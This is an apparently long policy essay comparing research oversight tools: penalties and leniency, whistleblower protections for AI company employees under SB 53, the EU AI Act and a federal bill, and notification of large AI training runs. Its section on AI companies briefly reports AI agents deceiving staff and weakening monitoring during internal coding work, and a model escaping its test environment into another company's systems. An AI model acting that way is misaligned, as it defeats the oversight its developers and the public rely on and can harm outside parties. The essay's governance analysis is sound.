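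In the following months, the National Institutes of Health asked grant holders to identify affected projects and suspended dozens of pathogen studies, including some on tuberculosis. The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the detailed policy, so researchers faced a severe penalty before the government had settled which research would incur it. Without a clear definition, cautious universities were likely to stop harmless work, and a reckless laboratory could claim that its experiments weren't covered.

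### When heavier penalties reduce reporting

Becker's condition treats the probability and severity of punishment as separate, but in research the probability often depends on the severity, because colleagues supply the evidence. Suppose the penalty for a breach is ten times the gain and the chance of punishment is 12%. The expected penalty is 1.2 times the gain, which is enough to deter. If the government then doubles the penalty, and colleagues become so reluctant to ruin someone that the chance of punishment falls to 4%, the expected penalty drops to 0.8 times the gain (0.04 × 20), which is too low to deter.

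These figures are invented, and little is known about how sharply reporting falls as penalties rise. Some witnesses in the European survey stayed silent to protect a student or a research group. But a severe penalty may also encourage reports from people who see no point in reporting a colleague if nothing will happen. Penalties are most likely to suppress reports when they fall on people who did nothing wrong. If a university could lose its life-science grants for five years over one professor's violation, the official who receives the first complaint has a strong reason to call it a misunderstanding.

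Supporters of institutional penalties can reply that the same threat makes universities supervise their staff more closely, and it probably does if universities expect outsiders to find out about a breach anyway. Governments could strengthen that effect by punishing concealment more heavily than the original breach. A hospital that reported a death within days would then face an inquiry, while one that hid it could lose its permission to run trials.

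### Leniency for people who come forward

Competition authorities have long dealt with offences that only the offenders know about. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has automatically granted immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel, if the department was not already investigating. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

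A similar offer of leniency could help in a laboratory, where the people with the best evidence have often taken part. An embryologist who has edited embryos for a secret project and then has doubts might, for example, face a 10% chance of punishment if she stays silent and certain punishment if she confesses. Halving her penalty would not persuade her to confess, because a certain half penalty is still five times worse than a 10% chance of a full one. The authorities would have to cut it by more than 90%. Limiting the offer to the first person who confesses would also give her a reason to hurry. Such an offer might have tempted Zhang Renli or Qin Jinzhou before the transfer in March 2018.

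Leniency spares people who deserve punishment, and a guilty scientist might exaggerate a colleague's role to get it. A project's leader could also go ahead with the experiment and confess only if it failed. Governments could avoid most of these problems by making leaders ineligible, requiring evidence that investigators can check, and ending the offer once an embryo has been transferred.

Honest mistakes should be handled differently from deliberate violations. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents don't qualify. A laboratory technician who discovers that a study has unintentionally gone beyond its ethics approval is in a similar position, and shouldn't have to confess to a prosecutor to avoid a penalty.

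## Whistleblower channels for employees of AI companies

An AI company can train a model, test it and use it internally before anyone outside knows it exists. The company does not need approval from an ethics committee or have to submit the work to a journal. Its employees see the test results, the security failures and the arguments about whether to release the model.

Some accidents at AI companies can't be seen from outside. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had tried to deceive its staff and weaken its monitoring systems while doing internal coding work, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If OpenAI had not disclosed this, only an employee could have revealed it.

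Much of what worries these employees is also legal, at least until something goes wrong. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a hacking test escaped its environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who campaign for stronger protection, say they think it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand. Most American laws for private-sector whistleblowers cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, and running a test in an insecure environment usually isn't a crime, even though breaking into another company's computers is.

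### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

AI companies often pay their staff partly in equity, which an employer may be able to threaten when someone leaves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 with nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. To be sure of keeping it, he had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, which he refused to do.

The news site Vox made the agreements public that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and had his signature on them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

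The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with $2 million at stake who saw a 10% chance of losing it would still face an expected loss of $200,000 by speaking. The agreements also required signers to keep them secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no concerns or because they had signed.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six withheld their names. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board,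 regulators and an independent expert organization. They also wanted permission to criticize their employers publicly as long as they protected trade secrets, and to reveal confidential information about risks if every other channel had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members.

That July, unnamed whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to the authorities. Five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint and the agreements. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports people inside AI companies, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the complaint led to any action. The SEC investigates in private, so it may have done more than outsiders know. The press got OpenAI to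 change its agreements within days, while the complaint has had no visible result in more than two years.

### The companies' own channels

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month, Anthropic promised in its own safety rules that staff could anonymously report breaches of those rules and that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone raising safety concerns in public. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

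A company's own channel can accept concerns that no law covers, and the people who receive them understand the technology. But those people may also want to release the model. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a New York Times article reporting that some OpenAI employees warned that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, and that executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. If the article is right, the employees knew whom to tell but telling them made no difference, much as when Bradford Perez took his memo to Anil Potti's senior collaborator at Duke.

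### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must have an internal channel that lets certain employees report anonymously. It must update the employee every month on what it has done about the report, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. An American university, by contrast, doesn't have to tell a complainant whether an inquiry into research misconduct went any further.

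Employees can also take their concerns to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority, and the developer may not punish them for it or use a contract to prevent it. The law also protects reports to people inside the company who can act on them, but an employee who talks to a newspaper has to rely on other laws. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the law more broadly than its text supports, as forbidding agreements that would stop employees speaking publicly.

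SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a kind the act lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

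The danger clause may protect an employee who reasonably fears that a model will kill 60 people, but not one who is certain that it will kill 40. Employees usually can't estimate the number, which is a bigger problem. Someone who discovers that a test environment leaks, for example, knows that a model could get out but not how many people it would hurt.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of people the act protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors and probably most of the engineers who build the models.

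Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so SB 53 might not have covered him even if he had written to the Attorney General instead. Companies also have some control over who qualifies under SB 53, because they decide which employees are responsible for safety. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees in the state, but it mainly protects people who report violations of the law.

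An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to order the developer to stop and to pay her legal fees. She has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing even without her report.

### Europe and New York

The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models. In November 2025 it opened an online tool for people who work for or with those companies to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can report anonymously and use the tool to answer the office's questions and learn what happened to their report. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, so if a worker reports a breach and is then dismissed, the dismissal is presumed to be retaliation.

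European employees can more often point to a broken rule, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models. An employee who sees a company skip that assessment can report a breach without having to prove a danger. The AI Office also has technical staff, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models by demanding documents, testing models and imposing fines.

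An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, which can examine the model, but she could not count on protection. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries. SB 53 protects reports to certain authorities, but foreign regulators are not among them.

New York's Attorney General opened a portal for AI whistleblowers in September 2026. The state's labour law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. They must normally try to notify their employer first. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception.

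New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027. It will give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information. An early version would also have banned retaliation against employees, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* in Whistleblower Network News. A company worth billions could have treated that penalty as a minor expense.

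Connecticut has also passed provisions for AI whistleblowers, and AIWI lists Michigan's AI Safety and Security Transparency Act among the measures with such provisions. An employee's rights therefore depend heavily on where she works, and colleagues on the same project may have different rights if they work in different states.

### What the federal bill would do

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office argued in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were deterring AI employees from approaching the federal government. The bill has sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the Senate committee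 handling the bill to support it.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), sets out the bill's terms, supports it and proposes changes. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in every state when they report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a weakness that might let a foreign power or a hacker steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone in the company with authority to investigate.

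An employee who proved retaliation would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including the cost of the case. She would need to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. She would have six years from the retaliation to complain, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that was later, up to a maximum of ten years. The company could not use an agreement signed in advance to force the dispute into private arbitration.

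The condition about the company's response could undo much of this. Suppose an engineer warns that a test environment is insecure. Her manager installs a patch that she considers useless, so she writes to a member of Congress, and the company fires her. The company can argue that it responded appropriately and that the bill therefore doesn't protect her. She would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the patch was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues say that no comparable federal law imposes this double burden, and they want Congress to delete the condition. Deleting it would be sensible, since an employee who goes outside the company usually does so because she disagrees with its response.

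Double back pay may also be too little in an industry that pays in equity. An engineer who loses a year's salary of $300,000 would receive $600,000, but she might also have lost $2 million in unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have not settled whether such equity counts as back pay, and they want the bill to mention it. They also propose protecting employees' visa status and fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

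The bill does not cover the staff of independent organizations that test a developer's models before release. These evaluators may learn that a developer reported only its favourable results, or released a model whose tests revealed a serious danger. But they work for the testing organization, often under a partnership in which the developer pays nothing, so they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. The developer could also retaliate without dismissing anyone, by ending the evaluators' access to its models.

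This gap will matter more as evaluators gain access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access to their systems. Anthropic then circulated a draft federal bill that would require registered evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours, as Lau and colleagues describe. Under such a law, an evaluator could have a legal duty to report but no protection for doing so. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access under a written agreement.

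Their proposal has a precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud against the shareholders of public companies. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act failed at the Labor Department, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the act also covered the employees of a public company's contractors. AI evaluators could face a similar wait for protection if Congress passes the bill as it stands.

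### The bill's progress in Congress

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

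Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had already proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment adds contractors. The original bill already covers independent contractors, so the change presumably helps employees of contracting firms. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the final defence bill was still unsettled and that lawmakers were pressing to use it to limit exports of AI chips to China. Grassley's separate bill expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

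The Great American AI Act, a draft in the House of Representatives, also contained whistleblower protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its two authors split it into 11 bills to get it through the committees, and that one author, Jay Obernolte, said in September that Congress could recombine them for a vote in December.

Federal legislation could also weaken existing protections. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state AI laws, including SB 53, although the company said after criticism that it would revise this part. If Congress overrode all of SB 53 without passing its own whistleblower protections, employees in California would lose the only protections written for their industry.

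### How AI channels differ from biomedical ones

The table compares the main AI channels with those for American biomedical research.

| | US biomedical research | California's SB 53 | EU AI Office | Federal AI whistleblower bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined breach | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism; separately, breaches of the rules on research on people | Breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breach of the AI Act | Breach of federal law, a security weakness, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
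| Recipient's expertise | Specialists at universities, ORI and the FDA | Company staff know the technology; the Attorney General's office is mainly lawyers | Technical and legal staff | Depends on the recipient |
| Power to inspect | Universities can take custody of records; the FDA can inspect trial sites | The Attorney General can investigate and sue, but the act creates no routine inspections | Can demand documents and test models | Adds none |
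| Remedy for retaliation | Depends on the law; the False Claims Act gives reinstatement and double back pay | Court orders and legal fees | Remedies under national law, including compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |
| Reward | A share of recovered federal money under the False Claims Act | None | None | None |
| Outsiders | Anyone may report, but most laws protect only employees | Does not protect contractors or outside evaluators | The directive also covers contractors, the self-employed and trainees | Covers independent contractors but not outside evaluators |

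A nurse can report a dangerous drug trial to the FDA, which has the expertise to assess the trial and the power to halt it. Employees of American AI companies have no comparable agency to report to. The federal government's AI specialists work at a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in October 2026 helped publish voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. NIST is not a regulator, so an employee who reported to the centre might not be protected under Grassley's bill, which lists regulatory and law enforcement agencies as recipients. Congress could fix this by adding the centre to the list, but someone else would still need the power to act on the centre's conclusions.

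The AI proposals are better than the biomedical rules in one respect. Grassley's bill covers some dangers that break no law, whereas the federal research misconduct rule lets a university close a complaint about a dangerous experiment if nobody has falsified anything. The broader coverage suits AI, where the law often lags behind the technology. It also relies more on the judgement of whoever receives the report, because deciding whether a danger is substantial takes more expertise than deciding whether someone copied an image.

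The AI laws offer no rewards, but some employees could earn one under other laws. According to Legal 500, the False Claims Act could apply to a company that defrauds the government over its AI products, and the SEC pays for information about securities fraud. The SEC's rewards may soon matter more, because Anthropic publicly filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Once Anthropic is listed, an employee who reasonably believes that it has misled shareholders about a safety failure could seek protection under Sarbanes-Oxley for reporting the deception, but not for reporting the danger itself.

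### Disputed dismissals

Outsiders can't yet tell how often employees use the new official channels. Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of employees' reports. The best-known warnings so far have come through the press, an open letter and a resignation.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 shows how hard it is to establish retaliation. Aschenbrenner, a researcher, had sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing sensitive material. He also said the company had told him the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

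In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. In the preceding weeks, according to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Either company account could be true, and raising a concern doesn't make an employee immune from dismissal. Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. If such a rule had covered the executive's objections, OpenAI would have had to produce evidence of its own reason for the dismissal. A company that hadn't retaliated should usually be able to do that from its records. The presumption wouldn't apply if an employer waited until the 90 days had passed, though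 the employee could still try to show that her report had contributed to the decision.

Colleagues see a critic leave but cannot examine the evidence, so the effect on them is the same whoever was right. The policy paper *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* cites anonymous surveys in which AI employees said they feared retaliation.

### Trade secrets, security and unfounded alarms

AI companies have good reasons for confidentiality. A rival could save years of work by learning how a company trained its model, and a disgruntled employee could use a safety complaint as an excuse to reveal the method. The "Right to Warn" letter accepts that employees who criticize a company in public should protect its trade secrets.

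Reporting to an official is easier to reconcile with secrecy. A 2016 federal law allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover reports of dangers that are still legal, so an AI whistleblower law should extend the same immunity to them. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, so competitors can't use such requests to obtain them from the state.

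The security objection is more serious. A report about a weakness could help someone steal a model or bypass its safeguards, and Grassley's bill would let employees send it to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, some of whose offices are easier to hack than others. But a useful report rarely needs the dangerous details. An employee can name the test that failed and tell officials which documents to demand. Gitau and colleagues also want to protect public disclosure if other reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. The last condition is the riskiest, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed may lead to the attack the employee fears.

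AI researchers also disagree deeply about which dangers are real. In September 2026, President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". Coxon resigned because he feared for everyone's life. Critics can reasonably worry that employees who think AI development itself is reckless will report every new model as a public danger.

The bill's requirement that a danger be "substantial and specific" answers part of this objection. Judges have experience with the phrase because it has applied to federal employees for decades. A general fear of superintelligence would probably not qualify, but a failed test that the company concealed might. Forbidding retaliation also doesn't oblige anyone to believe a report or stop a release. The number of reports should be manageable too. If one employee in fifty at a company of 5,000 reported something each year, the recipient would get about two reports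 a week.

Companies could respond to stronger whistleblower protection by telling fewer employees about worrying results. Whistleblower law offers no good remedy for this, because it protects people who reveal what they know but cannot make an employer inform them. SB 53 may make the problem slightly worse, since a company can reduce the number of employees the act protects by giving fewer of them responsibility for safety.

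## Notification of large AI training runs compared with trial registration

Employees of an AI company can report only what they know, and the company can limit that. A government could instead require the company to notify it of large training runs, much as sponsors register clinical trials. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, so a company has to plan and pay for one well before it has a model to use or sell. Officials notified at that stage would have time to ask how the company planned to test and secure the model.

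### How a compute threshold works

A law on large training runs has to define "large" in a way that a company can apply before the run begins, when there is no trained model to examine. Most legislators have therefore chosen a compute threshold, under which the duty applies to runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP.

Developers can estimate that number in advance from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

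FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often short words or parts of words, that the model learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

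6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the 10^26 used in American rules. A developer training a model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

The formula describes only pretraining. Developers then train the model further, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. American rules also count this further training toward the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning crosses the threshold during reinforcement learning. The total is harder to predict because the model may generate millions of attempts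 that the developer then discards.

### The American rule that never took effect

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 came closest to requiring advance notice of individual training runs in the United States. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about current or planned training of models above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the work from theft, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

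In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule. Each quarter, companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months, and any very large computing cluster they had or planned to acquire. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds, which would have meant at most about 60 regular reports a year, few enough for one official to read.

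Officials could also have checked the two kinds of report against each other. If a company had declared a huge cluster but no training run, an official could have asked what the cluster was doing. This would have been like comparing ethics committees' approvals with a trial registry, except that the company would have supplied both lists.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finalized the rule. So nobody knows whether companies would have reported honestly or officials would have asked useful questions.

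### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires notice of individual models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that could cause serious harm across the EU, which the Act calls systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will.

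The second half of that rule makes early notice possible. Developers allocate chips before a run begins, so they usually know roughly how much compute they will use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they should estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts and notify the Commission if they expect to pass the threshold. A provider that follows the guidelines will notify the Commission months before it has a finished model.

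The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject this argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. A company therefore can't be sure of avoiding the rules by stopping training just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

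The public sees much less than the Commission. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but not the notifications, their dates or their number. Outsiders can check the list for missing models, since the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. But they can't tell whether a company notified the Commission before training or a year afterwards. Trial registries publish the dates needed to make the equivalent check for trials.

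The act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the EU market, so a model that a company trains in California and uses only for its own research may never need an entry.

### New York registers the company

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's registration requirement begins on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its online registration portal on 10 November.

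New York's disclosure duty applies to companies rather than to individual training runs. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), which reproduces the statute, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The company gives its names and offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if that information changes materially or a model changes owner. The items the statute lists do not include a model's name, the compute used or the date training began. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

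A registered company can therefore start new training runs without notifying New York. Registration still has some use, because officials would know whom to call in an emergency. But most of the companies on the list will already be well known.

The definition could also miss a company that nobody has heard of. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to use more than 10^26 FLOP, but it has to register only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would not have to register.

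California's SB 53 uses the same compute threshold but does not require developers to register a training run or give notice of one. Developers publish a report when they release a new model, and large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An official who reads these summaries might learn about a model before its release, but not before its training.

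### The federal drafts

Federal proposals moved towards registration during 2026. In the June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the main disclosure about each model is a public report at deployment. In July the draft's two authors introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and added a register of large developers that closely resembles New York's.

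The federal register would start a year after the bill became law. It would cover developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test would catch some heavily funded companies that New York's would miss, but not a company without revenue. The penalty for developing a frontier model without registering would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. Like New York's register, the federal one would list companies rather than individual training runs.

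The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary could halt a training run but would not routinely be notified that one had begun. The biggest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would report to the government at least every six months and refer imminent risks within 72 hours. Those assessors might provide that notice if they asked about training plans.

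The bill's future is uncertain. Saxena reported in September that Jay Obernolte, its Republican author, hoped for a committee hearing in November. By 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. The July version would override state laws on frontier safety, including New York's, but Trahan's would override only weaker ones. She also wanted companies to disclose when AI systems were helping to build new models with little human involvement. Officials could learn more about a training project from such disclosures than from its size.

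### Proposals for a registry of models

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models in an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued that governments could not regulate these models sensibly without knowing which ones existed and who was building them.

Hadfield developed the idea with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng in *AI Model Registries* (2024). They wanted each entry to cover a model's architecture and size, the compute and data used to train it, and the results of safety tests. Governments would protect the commercially sensitive parts. They proposed enforcing registration mainly by requiring other businesses to use only registered models, with fines as a second resort.

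Banning customers from using models whose training runs were not registered would resemble the medical journal editors' 2005 rule requiring trial registration, which worked because researchers wanted to publish. An AI company that wants customers would have a similarly strong reason to register. But the ban would not affect a model that a company keeps for itself, just as the journal rule does not affect researchers who do not want to publish.

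### Training runs and clinical trials compared

The table compares ordinary trial registration with three of these schemes.

| | Trial registration | US rule proposed in 2024 | EU Article 52 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is recorded | A study | Training runs and computing clusters | A model | A company |
| Timing | Ideally before the first participant enrols | Quarterly, including plans for the next six months | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing that the model will | Before the company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state |
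| Public access | Nearly the whole entry | None | A list of models | A list of companies |
| Prior approval | An ethics committee must approve the study separately | None | None | None |
| What gives it force | Journals refuse unregistered trials; some laws impose fines | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A penalty of $1,000 a day |
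| Who could notice a missing entry | Ethics committees, journals and participants | Officials comparing runs with clusters | The Commission, its scientific panel and outside analysts | Anyone who follows the industry |

The biggest difference is prior approval. When a sponsor registers a trial, an ethics committee should already have read the plan and had the chance to refuse it. Nobody outside an AI company has to approve a training run, so a notice may be the first that any outsider hears of it. This makes the notice more valuable, but it can protect people only if officials read it and somebody asks questions.

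Secrecy also prevents the outside scrutiny that has made trial registries useful. Anyone can search those registries, so outsiders could notice when trial results were late and could find He Jiankui's entry. The public could not have searched the American reports on training runs. Companies have a better argument for secrecy than most trial sponsors, since the size and timing of a run can reveal a commercial strategy. But when notices are confidential, only officials can tell whether companies are complying.

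New York's daily penalty would add up to $365,000 in a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for registration. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that violations of the act can also bring penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, and that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would enforce registration. Large companies will probably register anyway, because filing is easy and refusing would be embarrassing.

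### Who could notice an unreported run

A frontier AI training run is much harder to hide than He Jiankui's embryo editing, which required a laboratory, a few embryos and a cooperative clinic. An Nvidia H100 chip, a common model in 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. At that rate, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations and would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment.

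Officials might first check records of chip sales, but these become less useful once the chips change hands or the owner rents them out. Lau and colleagues describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. American agents investigated it for months, and the Commerce Department placed it under trade restrictions only in November 2026. The same month, the department issued a rule aimed at a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Nvidia also said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. Knowing a chip's location, however, doesn't show what it is computing or for whom.

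Cloud providers can see which customer has reserved 30,000 chips for three months, even if they can't read the customer's data. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. A similar duty for domestic customers would give officials a second list to check against developers' own notifications. It would work least well for the largest developers, because some own their data centres and others rent from their own investors.

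Power use is the weakest of the three signals. A new 40-megawatt load would stand out in a small town, but a company that already runs a 400-megawatt data centre could fit in the run without any visible change. Power records also don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. They might help locate an unknown data centre but are unlikely to reveal an unreported run inside a known one.

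These records could make it difficult for a new company to hide a training run, but they reveal much less about what an established company is doing with chips it is known to have. To find that out, officials would depend on inspections or an employee's disclosure.

### When training compute is a poor guide

Legislators chose compute as the criterion for notification in 2023 because bigger training runs had reliably produced more capable models. Since then, developers have improved models a great deal through work done after pretraining.

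In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula puts V3's training compute at 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

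*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, reviews techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use tools, and estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. Most of the techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A fivefold gain would make the 3.6 × 10^25 model in the worked example perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26, while its official total would hardly change. These gains apply to particular tasks, so the model would not improve that much at everything.

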